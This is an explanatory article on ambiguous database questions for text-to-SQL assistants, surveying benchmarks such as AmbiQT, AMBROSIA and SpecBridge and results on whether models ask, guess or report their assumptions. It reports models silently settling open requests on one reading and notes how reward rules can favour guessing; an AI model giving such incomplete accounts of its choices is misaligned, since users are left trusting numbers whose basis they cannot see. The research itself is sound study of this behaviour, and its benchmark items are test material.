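# Ambiguous database questions as a test of whether AI assistants ask or guess

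## What makes a database question ambiguous, and what can an assistant do about it?

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table describes one thing, such as a film, and each column gives one fact about all of them, such as their prices. The schema is the list of a database's tables and columns and how they connect. SQL is the standard language for getting answers out of such a database, and a request written in SQL is a query. A very small table named `film` might look like this:

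| title | price | days |
|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | $6 | 2 |
| Film 2 | $6 | 6 |

The price covers the whole rental, and the last column gives the length of the rental. The query

```
SELECT AVG(price) FROM film;
```

returns 6, the average price of a rental.

Many people who need such numbers cannot write SQL, so text-to-SQL systems write it for them. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that takes a question in ordinary language and the database schema, and produces a query that the database can run. Today the model is usually a large language model inside an assistant, and the person who asked often looks only at the result.

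### One question, two correct numbers

Suppose a user asks for the average rental price per day in Sakila, a sample database about a film-rental business. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) use this example in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. The stored rental rate is the cost of the full rental period, according to *The film Table* in MySQL's documentation for Sakila. No column gives a daily price, so a query has to calculate one, and there are two sensible ways to do it.

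The first takes each film's daily price and averages those. Film 1 costs $3 a day and Film 2 costs $1 a day, so the answer is (3 + 1)/2 = $2.00. The second divides the average price by the average duration, which gives 6/4 = $1.50. In SQL the two differ by a few characters:

```
AVG(price / days)
AVG(price) / AVG(days)
```

Both are valid averages of daily prices, but the second weights each film by its rental period, which again gives (2 × $3 + 6 × $1)/8 = $1.50. Someone comparing prices probably wants the first number, while someone calculating average income per day on loan probably wants the second. The two are equal when every film has the same rental period, or more generally when daily price and rental length are uncorrelated across the films.

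The two methods produce different results on the real Sakila data. Xu and colleagues report figures for three age ratings. Averaging daily prices gives 0.668 for G, 0.642 for PG and 0.662 for R, while dividing the averages gives 0.597, 0.600 and 0.616. G films are the most expensive of the three by the first method and the cheapest by the second, so even a user who wanted only the ranking would get a different answer depending on the method.

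Each of these two meanings is a *reading*: one reasonable meaning of a request, precise enough to write as one query. An *open request* is a request whose wording and context leave two or more readings standing. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, put this formally. Let *q* be the question, *D* the database and *K* any outside knowledge supplied with it, such as a company's definitions of its terms. Let *f*(*q*, *D*, *K*) be the set of non-equivalent queries that correctly answer the question. The question is ambiguous if

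$$|f(q, D, K)| \ge 2.$$

The set depends on *K*. If the company's documentation defines "price per day" as the average of the films' daily prices, the set shrinks to one query and the same request is no longer ambiguous.

Researchers define "non-equivalent" slightly differently. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, count two queries as different if they give different results on the database at hand. Sullutrone and colleagues count them as different if their results would differ for at least some possible contents of the database. If every film happened to rent for three days, the film request would be ambiguous by the second definition but not by the first. The first definition is suitable when a user just needs today's number, and the second when the user will run the same query again next month.

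The word "correctly" is harder to apply, because it requires somebody to judge which queries answer the question. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, attach a probability to each candidate query, which at least lets a far-fetched reading count for less than a natural one. In their own example, "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", one of the five candidate queries selects people who joined *during* 2020 and also includes the marketing department, which hardly anyone would accept as a reading. Convention can also settle a point that looks ambiguous. Xu and colleagues treat "between" as including both end values, since SQL and almost all existing benchmarks do. Whether a request is ambiguous is therefore partly a judgement about what a reasonable person could have meant.

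An assistant makes a *silent choice* when it settles an open request on one reading without telling the user. A query that crashes does little harm because the failure is visible, but after a silent choice the query runs and returns a plausible number. Checks for faulty SQL don't catch the problem either, because the SQL is correct for one reading. Xu and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of public debt and growth by Reinhart and Rogoff, which averaged growth within each country first and then across countries, much as the first film query averages within each film. With corrected data and every year counted equally, growth in the high-debt countries came out at 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. Part of that change comes from the corrections rather than the weighting, but someone who sees only the final figure has no way to notice a weighting decision like this one.

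### Where the open point lies

Some questions are ambiguous because of the database's schema. Bhaskar and colleagues, whose benchmark AmbiQT consists of such cases, give the example "What is the capacity of O2 Arena?" for a database with one column for standing capacity and another for seating capacity. The question would be clear if the database had only one capacity column.

Some questions are ambiguous because of their wording. Saparina and Lapata, whose benchmark is built around such ambiguities, give the example of a request to show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract. Grammatically, the contract condition can apply to both groups or only to the editors. If the database records contract types for both groups, the two readings return different lists of people.

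The film request belongs to a third kind, in which the columns and the grammar are clear but the calculation is not. Counting is a common source of trouble. Xu and colleagues take a question from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, that asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain partner bank. A query for this has to match accounts with their transactions, and the matched table lists an account once for each transaction it made. Counting the rows gives 2,260, and counting each account once gives 55. BIRD's own answer is 2,260, even though only 55 accounts match. Ties cause similar trouble. A query for the tallest superhero can return one hero or both of the two who share the top height.

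These calculation choices are probably the hardest for a user to anticipate. Someone who knows the arena has standing room might think to mention it, but someone asking for the tallest superhero is unlikely to think about ties. The assistant decides how to handle them in a short piece of SQL, and nothing in the request refers to that choice.

Some requests have far more than two readings. "List recent courses", an example from Sullutrone and colleagues, could mean courses from the last week, month, semester or year, or use any other cutoff. An assistant cannot respond to such a request by showing every answer.

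### Questions the database cannot answer

Unlike an ambiguous question, which has more than one correct query, an unanswerable question has none, so *f*(*q*, *D*, *K*) is empty. For example, Sullutrone and colleagues describe a university database that has a table of teachers and a table of courses but nothing that links them, so no query can correctly return the professors of the database course. The user's intention is already clear, so instead of asking a clarifying question, the assistant should explain that the database doesn't record who teaches each course.

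How the assistant explains the problem matters too. In *PRACTIQ*, Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2024) criticise an older collection of dialogues for replies such as "Sorry, I can't answer this question using SQL." Such a reply gives no reason, and they argue it can discourage people from asking more questions.

The formula doesn't separate the two categories as cleanly as it suggests. Sullutrone and colleagues class "List the students in my department" as ambiguous because there is one valid query for each department the user might belong to. They class a request for letter grades as unanswerable if nobody has supplied the rule for converting numbers to letters, but one could also say that this request has one valid query for each possible rule. In practice, the two cases differ in who has the missing fact. Users know their own department, so an assistant can resolve the first request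 by asking them, but they may not know the university's grading rule.

### Five possible responses

Faced with an open request, an assistant can do one of five things. For the film request they might look like this:

| Response | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Guess silently | $2.00. |
| Guess and state the assumption | $2.00, counting each film's daily price equally. |
| Return several readings | $2.00 if each film counts equally; $1.50 if you divide the average price by the average rental length. |
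| Ask | Should every film count equally, or should longer rentals weigh more? |
| Decline | This question is ambiguous. Try asking for the average of the films' daily prices. |

A silent guess requires no extra effort from the user at first, and it is the best of the five replies if it matches the intended reading. But the user cannot tell whether it does. Li and Jagadish, in *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases* (2014), imagine someone who asks for the average number of publications by Bob in each year and gets the answer "5". That answer doesn't show how the system understood the question, and a user who suspects an error can only rephrase the question and hope the system interprets it correctly.

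Stating the assumption adds a sentence to read, and another turn if the assumption was wrong. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, the documentation of a commercial assistant for business data, shows such a reply, which opens with "We interpreted your question as ..." and then gives the SQL. How much the statement helps depends on its wording. "$2.00, the average rental price per day" doesn't help, because it only repeats the request. Even an exact statement leaves the user to work out that another reading exists and that its result might be different.

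An assistant can return answers for several readings of a question and let the user pick one. Dong and colleagues recommend this for some questions about columns. If a user asks for the maximum capacity of all stadiums, for example, the assistant can return both standing and seating capacity, which saves the user a turn. But this means more to read and more queries to run, and the number of answers grows quickly. A request with three independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has eight possible answers, and one with ten has 1,024. Li and Jagadish warn that a complex request can have hundreds of candidate readings and that a list that long would only frustrate people.

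Asking scales better, because ten points with two possible readings each need at most ten questions. But each question interrupts the user, who must understand it and reply before getting an answer. *AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers multiple-choice questions to make replying easier. If a request mentions schools in "Fresno", the user picks the city or the county from a menu. They can also type in something else or skip an irrelevant question. Asking about points the user has already made clear wastes their time.

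The idea of letting the user choose predates assistants built on language models. NaLIR, the interface that Li and Jagadish built in 2014, resolved easy ambiguities without asking. For each hard one, it offered the user several readings and used the most likely one until the user chose.

The remaining response is to decline. In an engineering post, Snowflake says that its assistant, Cortex Analyst, rejects the question "What was the best product last year?" when several measures could define "best", and lists similar questions that it can answer confidently. Snowflake reasons that business users are better off with no answer than with a misleading one. But the user gets no number, and the list may not include what they meant. In practice, a refusal with good suggestions comes close to a clarifying question, and Xu and colleagues class Cortex Analyst's behaviour as asking. Unlike someone answering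 a clarifying question, though, a user who picks a suggestion starts again with a new question, because the programming interface in Snowflake's documentation handles each request separately.

### How training shapes the response

Which of the five a model tends to give depends partly on how its developers trained it. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses, so if the examples answer every database question with a single query, the model learns to do the same. In preference training, people, or a judge model used in their place, pick the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to respond in the preferred way. One method first trains a separate reward model to predict these choices and then trains the language model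 to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a fixed copy of the model from before this stage.

Reinforcement learning is the broader technique in which a model produces its own responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The reward may come from a reward model or from a program that runs the query and checks the result. The rule for assigning rewards matters a great deal for open requests. Suppose the rule accepts only one of the two film queries and the model cannot tell which. A silent guess is then rewarded half the time, while a clarifying question that ends the exchange gets nothing, so training would push the model towards guessing. Xu and colleagues suggest instead a rule that would reward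 a reply to an open request only if it returned both readings, and would reduce the reward for each needless alternative when the request was already specific.

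## Why study asking and guessing on databases?

A reward rule of that kind only works if a program can tell whether a reply covers every reading of a request, which no program can do for most requests to an assistant. For example, when someone asks for help with a wedding speech, nobody could list all the speeches they might have in mind or check whether a given draft is one of them.

Factual questions are easier, but their valid answers can still be hard to list. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, and a dubbed version would add another name. Whoever writes the list of valid answers has to know all this. AmbigQA, a well-known collection of such questions, relies on annotators for its lists, and Tang and colleagues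 found many of the lists incomplete or wrong. They therefore put together 100 questions, mostly from AmbigQA, with more careful lists. Asked to name all plausible answers, GPT-5.5 scored 68 out of 100 on the careful set and 47 on 1,000 questions from the original. The score combines the share of expected answers the model found with the share of its own answers that were expected. Tang and colleagues think annotation errors probably explain the gap.

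A database's tables contain everything needed for an answer, and each reading of a question is a query that a program can run. In *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), for example, a request to "return the rating of each hotel" might refer to the hotel's stars, its guest reviews or both. It is hard to decide automatically whether two English sentences mean the same thing, so Saparina and Lapata turn each sentence into a query, run the queries and compare the results. The comparison also shows which readings are missing from a model's list.

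Changing a single phrase can also make a database request specific. If a model calculates both averages of the film prices when the request spells them out, but gives only one when the wording is ambiguous, its arithmetic isn't the problem. A chat about a wedding speech offers no comparable way to separate what a model can't do from what it doesn't mention. Language models also write SQL fairly well already, which is one reason Saparina and Lapata chose it for AMBROSIA, since they wanted to study ambiguity without interference from faulty code.

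### Three ways to build the test

An ordinary text-to-SQL benchmark pairs each question with one *reference query*, which counts as the correct answer. A model's query is an *execution match* if it returns the same result as the reference query. A test of ambiguity needs at least two reference queries for the same question, and researchers have produced them in different ways.

Bhaskar and colleagues built AmbiQT from Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark. They changed the database schemas and left the questions alone, which gave them more control. In one kind of edit, they asked ChatGPT for two synonyms of a column name and replaced the column with two columns named after the synonyms. A question about the names of high-school students then has two reference queries, one using `full_name` and the other `given_name`. They dropped the original name because Spider's questions often repeat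 column names word for word, so keeping it would have made one reading the obvious choice.

They edited table names in the same way. They also copied some columns into separate tables, so that a query could read the column directly or join two tables to get it. Finally, they stored some averages and totals in advance, so that a query could calculate the figure or look it up. The benchmark has 1,240 questions with ambiguous columns, 1,417 with ambiguous tables, 288 with optional joins and 101 with stored figures.

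To score a system, Bhaskar and colleagues take its five best queries for each question. One score counts the questions for which at least one reference query has a match among the five. A stricter score, *full coverage*, is the share of open requests for which both reference queries have a match, meaning that the system returns every listed reading. The five queries may not vary much. For the question about students, three of the five queries from one model used `given_name`, two used column names that weren't in the schema, and none used `full_name`.

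Saparina and Lapata object that such databases are unrealistic, since no sensible designer would keep a table of screenwriters and an identical table of scriptwriters. Duplicates are also a problem because the user loses nothing when the assistant silently picks one of two columns that hold the same data. In their 2025 work, Saparina and Lapata also had to cut AmbiQT's roughly 3,000 examples to 1,800 because the queries for the rest returned nothing.

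AMBROSIA instead uses 846 small databases that a language model generated from scratch, each designed to support a particular ambiguity. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a separate list for each gym, or the activities that all the gyms offer. Linguists call this *scope ambiguity*, because it is unclear how "each" applies. So that both readings have a sensible answer, the gyms in the database offer different classes but have one, yoga, in common.

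The request about work-for-hire contracts in the previous section is an example of *attachment ambiguity*. The third type is *vagueness*. For example, the answer to "Who issued CD Special?" could be a bank, a branch or both, so the question has three reference queries.

People wrote the 1,277 ambiguous questions, as well as 2,965 unambiguous ones that each state a single reading. Saparina and Lapata ran the reference queries to confirm that each returned something and that the results differed.

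They report three scores: *recall*, the share of the readings that a model finds; *precision*, the share of its queries that are correct; and full coverage, which again requires every reading. A model that answers the gym question with a correct list for each gym and one faulty query has 50% recall and 50% precision, and gets no credit for full coverage. Each unwanted result lowers precision on the unambiguous questions, so a model that adds alternatives to everything scores worse. The databases have clear names and only about three to five rows per table, so each one fits in the prompt. Saparina and Lapata accept that real databases are messier.

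Neither benchmark covers choices about how to calculate a number, such as the two averages of film prices. Xu and colleagues built SpecBridge to cover these choices, using 12 existing databases unchanged. To find choices that arise in practice, they looked at questions from BIRD and Spider that a model had answered wrongly. They replaced each question with an exact description of the reference query. If the model then succeeded, the original wording had caused the failure, sometimes by leaving a choice open.

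A program next generated new queries on the 12 databases. For each query, Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, proposed a choice of a kind found in those failures and edited the SQL to produce the other reading. The program ran both versions and kept only pairs with different results. Opus then wrote three requests, which Xu and colleagues call a *request set*. This is the set for the film example:

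| Request | The phrase that differs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "the average of each film's daily price" | Average of the daily prices |
| Specific | "average price divided by average duration" | Ratio of the two averages |
| Open | "average rental price per day" | Either one, with the choice named |

The rest of the wording is the same in all three requests. Each is for the figures by age rating, along with the average replacement cost, and for a comparison with the average across ratings.

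The specific requests measure *computing*, and an execution match is enough to score them because each has one correct result. The open request measures *reporting*. The prompt includes instructions to state any important assumption and to give SQL for other readings that the request supports. A program then checks whether the model's queries cover both readings, and a separate language model judges whether the explanation names the choice. For the film request, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both returned only the average of daily prices, but Luna's output also included a note to the user that there was a choice. AmbiQT's scoring would rate the two replies as equally good despite this difference.

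The remaining measure counts *false alarms*, in which a model reports an ambiguity that the wording has already settled. In one set, for example, a specific request said to drop any districts tied with the tenth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered it correctly but still described the treatment of ties as open. Without this measure, a model could score high on reporting by attaching a warning to every answer.

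The three requests together show why a reading is missing. If a model can compute both readings separately but returns only one for the open request, it has failed to report the other. This failure accounts for most of the readings that the four tested models missed.

### What running a query cannot check

An execution match shows that two queries return the same result on one database. On a small database, a wrong query can match by chance. More fundamentally, the database doesn't record which reading of the question the user meant, so a benchmark with one reference query per question relies on the reading of whoever wrote that query.

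Xu and colleagues measured how often this choice changes the answer in BIRD. They looked for questions where neither the wording nor BIRD's hints settled the choice with a word such as "all" for ties or "distinct" for counts. They could edit the reference query to test the other reading for 664 of these questions in BIRD's development set. The answer changed for 156 of them, or 23%. Those 156 make up about a tenth of the development set.

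They then gave four models 137 questions on which a different treatment of ties, counting or joins changed the answer. Two authors checked whether the other reading was valid and found that it was for 79 questions. Of the models' 316 answers to these 79 questions, 80 (25%) matched BIRD's reference queries and another 99 matched the other reading. Counting both as correct raises accuracy to 179 out of 316, or 57%.

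The 25% is far below the models' general scores on BIRD because Xu and colleagues picked questions where a second interpretation changes the answer. The same models got between 49% and 74% right on a separate sample of BIRD questions.

On 17 of the 79 questions, all four models returned the reading that BIRD marks wrong. Three of these were:

| Question about | BIRD's answer | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
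| Cards in the set Coldsnap with the highest mana cost | 1 card | 12 tied cards |
| Banned cards with a white border | 258 rows | 89 cards |
| Patients diagnosed with SJS who have normal total protein | 780 lab records | 37 patients |

The last of these looks more like a mistake in BIRD than an ambiguity. Someone who asks how many patients have a normal protein level wants a count of patients, so 780, a count of lab records, is not a sensible answer. Xu and colleagues try to separate errors in the reference queries from open choices, but that is hard in cases like this one. BIRD marks a good answer wrong either way, but the rise from 25% to 57% probably reflects some errors as well as ambiguity.

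Which reading a benchmark accepts also depends on who wrote its questions. Some questions ask for an extreme value, such as the tallest superhero, without saying how to handle ties. For these questions, the reference queries written specifically for BIRD and Spider return a single row in over 90% of cases. But Spider also includes questions from older collections, and in two of these, Geo and Restaurants, only 21 of 247 such queries do.

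Counting shows a similar split. BIRD's reference queries usually count the rows of a matched table, as in the question about accounts in North Bohemia. Among the questions Spider took from three other collections, none of the 39 relevant queries does this. A model that follows BIRD's convention will therefore be right on BIRD and wrong on parts of Spider, even for the same wording. Each dataset's training questions also follow its convention, so a model given examples from them can pick up the convention and score better without understanding users any better.

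Conventions are more widely shared for "between", missing values and the type of join, where every group of authors takes the same reading in at least 91% of open questions. This agreement is reasonable evidence of what people usually mean. On ties and counting, the reference queries mostly reflect the habits of a particular group.

### Is the ambiguity artificial?

Researchers created the ambiguity in all three tests. AmbiQT's duplicate columns are the clearest case, but SpecBridge's requests are artificial too, since a program generated the queries and a language model wrote the wording. Some of the requests are also rather elaborate. One in Xu and colleagues asks for the ten largest ratios of a stock-market transaction's average short interest to a baseline for its type of order. The baseline can count each transaction once or each measurement once. The choice changes all ten output rows,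 but in the row that they print, the ratio only moves from 2.048 to 2.050, a difference few analysts would want to be interrupted about.

The BIRD audit partly answers this objection, because it uses questions that other people wrote for another purpose. Bhaskar and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database were underspecified, and another that 11% of queries had ambiguous column names. The figures differ partly because they count different things, but even the lower one suggests that the problem is common.

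Researchers can also check whether generated questions behave like human ones. *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) generates ambiguous questions from any table a user supplies. Given a table of airline limits, the program identifies the columns for baggage weight and number of bags as related, and prompts a language model for a term that covers both. It then produces the question "What is the maximum baggage limit for each airline?" with one query per column. Four models scored about the same on the generated questions as on human-written ones, especially for scope and attachment, but the results differed noticeably between public and proprietary data. Generated wording therefore seems to be an acceptable substitute for human wording, though results on a public database may be a poor guide to results on a company's own.

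Using several tests also reduces the risk that a result depends on the quirks of one. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on both AMBROSIA and AmbiQT. But constructed tests, even many of them, can't show how often users make open requests. AMBROSIA contains 501 scope questions because it was designed to include them, and real users may ask such questions much less often.

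### Who decides what is ambiguous?

People also disagree about which requests are open. In SpecBridge, 307 request sets passed all the automatic checks, which included a review by two language models. Two authors then read the sets without seeing any test results and kept only the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. In most of the sets they rejected, the open request already favoured one reading. For example, the words "passes" and "clears" suggest that a value must be strictly above a threshold. They also rejected all 17 sets about date ranges, because the convention for "between" settles them. The published results use the 204 remaining sets that involve the kinds of choice on which real reference queries differ.

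Language models also disagree with each other. Xu and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each explain why models had failed certain benchmark questions, and the two gave the same cause for only 53% of them. Sol found an open choice in 35 questions and Opus in 16. AMBROSIA and SpecBridge both define ambiguity to exclude doubts about the answer's format, such as whether to include an extra column, although a user might reasonably care about that.

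SpecBridge's main result doesn't seem to depend on the disputed cases. Among the sets where a model could compute both readings, the four models returned both for 15% to 58% of the open requests. Without the human review, the range was 11% to 48%. One would expect these lower figures if some of the rejected requests had only one natural reading and the models rightly gave only that. However, the benchmark's own authors did the review, and a panel of working analysts might have kept different requests.

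Tang and colleagues question an assumption behind all of these labels, namely that a request is either ambiguous or not, whichever model answers it. Let *W*(*x*) be the set of valid answers to a question *x*, and let *M*(*x*) be the valid answers that a particular model can produce. They call the size of *W*(*x*) the *world ambiguity* of the question and the size of *M*(*x*) its *model ambiguity*. A question is ambiguous for the model if

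$$|M(x)| \ge 2.$$

A model that has only learned about the 2016 *Jungle Book* film can produce only one answer to the question about the snake, so the question isn't ambiguous for that model. Tang and colleagues conclude from this that a model should decline if *M*(*x*) is empty, answer if it contains one answer, and ask if it contains more.

The distinction matters less for databases, because the model receives the schema and often the data, and doesn't have to remember who was in a film. It may still be unable to write one of the queries, but paired requests can detect this. Tang and colleagues determine *M*(*x*) in much the same way, by giving the model an unambiguous version of the question for each reading and checking whether it reliably returns the expected answer. They did this for 96 requests from AMBROSIA. SpecBridge's specific requests provide the same information. When Xu and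 colleagues count only the sets in which a model computes both readings, the requests they count are also ambiguous by the model-dependent definition.

The definition is less convincing as a rule for how to respond. A model that could calculate only the average of daily film prices would follow the rule by giving that average, and a user who wanted the other average would not be told there was a choice. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that *M*(*x*) leaves out readings that a model recognises but cannot answer. For example, a model might know that there are two *Jungle Book* films but remember the cast of only one, and it would still be useful for it to ask which film the user meant. Model ambiguity can help explain why a model did not raise a choice, but whether the user needed to know about it depends on the readings the request allows.

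## Do current models ask, guess or report the choice?

Xu and colleagues ran SpecBridge's 204 request sets on four models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI. Haiku and Luna are the smaller models in each pair. Each model was given the schema and its documentation and answered each request in one reply, without running any queries.

The prompt tells the model to state its assumptions and give other readings, which a careful assistant would otherwise have to think of unaided. Without this instruction, models would probably report fewer choices. A reply consists of a main query, up to two alternatives and an explanation, so the scoring has no place for a clarifying question. The results therefore show how often models report a choice when told to, not how often they would ask about it unprompted.

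The models answered specific requests correctly in 80–98% of sets but did much worse on the open requests. In the sets where a model had answered both specific requests correctly, Sonnet returned both readings for 58% of the open requests, Sol for 48%, Haiku for 31% and Luna for 15%. All four gave the average of the films' daily prices as their main answer to the film request, and only Sonnet also gave the ratio of the two averages.

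The models named the choice in 38–70% of all sets. Among the sets where a model named it and could compute both readings, it gave the query for only one of them in 10–65% of cases, and Luna did so most often. Such a reply warns the user, who then has to ask again to get the other number.

When a model states its reading, the statement matches the SQL in 99–100% of responses. When the models err, they mostly say too little, and they rarely raise a choice that the wording has settled. On the specific requests, no model returned the other reading, and each called the choice open in at most one response out of 204. Each model also offered alternatives on other points in 4 to 20 responses, but Xu and colleagues don't count these as false alarms because the sets don't test those points.

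Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each reply named the choice, and it might have favoured the two models from its own developer. Xu and colleagues checked for this bias and found none. For example, among replies that gave only one reading, Opus judged that Luna named the choice more often than any other model did.

### Can the model not write the query, or does it leave it out?

Models could usually write the queries they left out. In 72–94% of the sets where a model missed a reading, the same model computed that reading correctly when given the specific request for it alone.

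Better tools further reduce the failures due to inability. When Xu and colleagues let the models explore the database first, in up to six rounds of five queries, Sonnet answered 396 of the 408 specific requests correctly and Sol answered 395.

When a request spells out the calculation, a correct answer shows only that the model can write the SQL, not that it noticed the second reading when the request was ambiguous. What Xu and colleagues call a failure to report could therefore mean that the model noticed the choice but didn't mention it, or that it never noticed it.

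Models asked only for SQL mostly repeat the same reading, so generating more answers doesn't help much. Xu and colleagues asked each model five times for SQL alone on 55 randomly chosen sets. The five queries included both readings in at most 14 sets for any model, whereas a single reply from Sonnet to the full prompt included both in 34.

The same analysis of AMBROSIA gives a less lopsided result. On 120 ambiguous questions per model, the models could compute 49–66% of the readings they missed, so inability may explain a third to a half of the misses. But even when a model answered every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it returned all the readings of the ambiguous one only 12–28% of the time. AMBROSIA's ambiguities lie in the wording, so the problem extends beyond choices about how to calculate a number.

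### Why models miss ties and counting units

The results vary widely with the kind of choice. Among the sets where Sonnet could compute both readings, it returned both for 68% of those about the level at which to average (like the film request), 43% of those about what to count, and one of the 22 about ties. No model returned both readings for more than one tie set.

The SQL suggests why. A natural query for the tallest superhero is

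```
SELECT name FROM superhero
ORDER BY height DESC LIMIT 1;
```

`LIMIT 1` drops any other hero who shares the top height. To keep them all, the query would have to compare every height with the maximum. A model can write `LIMIT 1` because it is the ordinary way to express "tallest", and nothing in the request refers to ties. Similarly, a plain `COUNT(*)` on a matched table counts rows, even when nothing in the request refers to rows. The film request at least contains the words "average" and "per day", which point to the calculation in question.

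Cutoffs show how much the wording matters. In 40 of the 42 cutoff sets, the open request gives a value "as the cutoff" or "threshold" without a word such as "above" or "at least". This makes it easy to notice that the request doesn't say whether to include the value itself, and the models returned both readings in 115 of the 159 cases where they could compute both. Cutoffs make up a fifth of the request sets and raise the overall results, so the same models would do worse on a benchmark with more ties and fewer cutoffs.

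Users also can't rely on models to settle these choices consistently. In 61 sets about ties or counting, one reading follows the usual convention in BIRD and Spider, which is to return one row for a tie and count the rows of a matched table. When a model's main answer was one of the two readings, it was the conventional one in 76–91% of cases. The conventional query is also the simpler one, so the models may be following a habit from benchmarks or just writing the shortest SQL. But on BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, the preference reversed, with 37 answers matching the conventional reference query and 90 matching the other reading.

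### Do models notice ambiguity that they don't mention?

One way to find out is to ask them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, did this with factual questions instead of database requests. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate task, judged whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked the answers for clarifying questions. These are the percentages for six of the ten models:

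| Model | Judges ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judges clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

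No model asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of its answers. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't tell the user about it.

The evidence that models recognize ambiguity is weaker than that conclusion suggests. GPT-4o classified 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't distinguish them from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two groups, and the largest difference for any of the ten models was about 24 percentage points. Errors in AmbigQA's labels could explain some of this, since a question labelled clear may have several answers. But GPT-4o also classified as ambiguous 65% of the rewritten questions, which were meant to have only one reading.

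The low rate of asking is more convincing, though the task was to answer the question directly, which may discourage asking. GPT-5 nano's labels are also inconsistent. It labelled none of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as refusals and almost none as containing clarifying questions. Those labels imply that about 99% were plain answers, but it labelled only 92% that way. Even if all the remaining responses contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked in about 8% of cases.

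The models asked even less often when Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with each question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. A database assistant always has a schema, which might have a similar effect, but this experiment doesn't test that.

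The models are also old. The text names two Claude 3.5 models, and although one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models instead, even those came out in 2025. Newer models may be better at recognising a clear request, at least on databases. Xu and colleagues propose a method in which the model lists a request's possible readings before answering. With this method, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol found no open choice in 86–90% of specific requests.

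### Reading the request or comparing queries

An assistant can also look for ambiguities by comparing the SQL queries it might write for a request. In the workshop paper *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, Liu and Erdelt (2026) compared this method, sampling, with asking a model to flag ambiguities in the request. For flagging, the model reads the request, the schema and any definitions supplied, then writes a clarifying question for every ambiguity it can find. For sampling, the model writes ten different queries for the request, then turns the differences between them into clarifying questions.

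They tested both methods on 300 tasks from BIRD-Interact, a benchmark in which a system can ask a simulated user questions. The tasks come with 1,550 annotated ambiguities, and a language model checked which of them each question addressed. The table gives the percentage of these ambiguities that the questions addressed, as a range across four models: GLM-4.5-Air, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

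| What is ambiguous | Flagging | Sampling | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated ambiguities | 57–63 | 47–66 | 61–72 |
| Which table or column a term means | 80–91 | 53–86 | 87–97 |
| Whether to keep rows without a match in another table | 20–38 | 39–86 | 48–89 |
| How to treat missing values | 12–23 | 14–38 | 18–41 |
| Sort order | 37–68 | 28–53 | 40–75 |
| Rounding | 4–10 | 2–15 | 6–19 |

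The two methods have similar overall figures but find different ambiguities. Flagging is better at finding vague terms in the request, while sampling is better at finding choices that arise only once the model writes the query, especially how to join tables. When flagging ambiguities in a request about museum artifacts, for example, GLM-4.5-Air asked which priority measure to use for each dynasty. After comparing queries for the same request, it asked how to join records when related data might be missing.

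The division isn't perfect, since flagging finds more of the ambiguities in sort order even though these concern the SQL. The overall figures also understate both methods, because the benchmark can list a concept twice when it hides the definition from the system, but credits each question with only one of the two entries.

This partly answers whether models notice the choices they leave out. A model that reads a request carefully but doesn't mention the join probably hasn't noticed it yet. Repeating the flagging step ten times didn't eliminate these omissions, so the join seems hard to identify from the request alone.

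Rounding is different. In 44% of the tasks with an annotated rounding choice, the sampled queries visibly differed in how they rounded. Yet in 87% of the misses on those tasks, the model asked nothing about rounding even though the conflicting queries were in its context. Liu and Erdelt think the models treat rounding as cosmetic. That is often reasonable, because users would tire of an assistant that asked about every decimal place.

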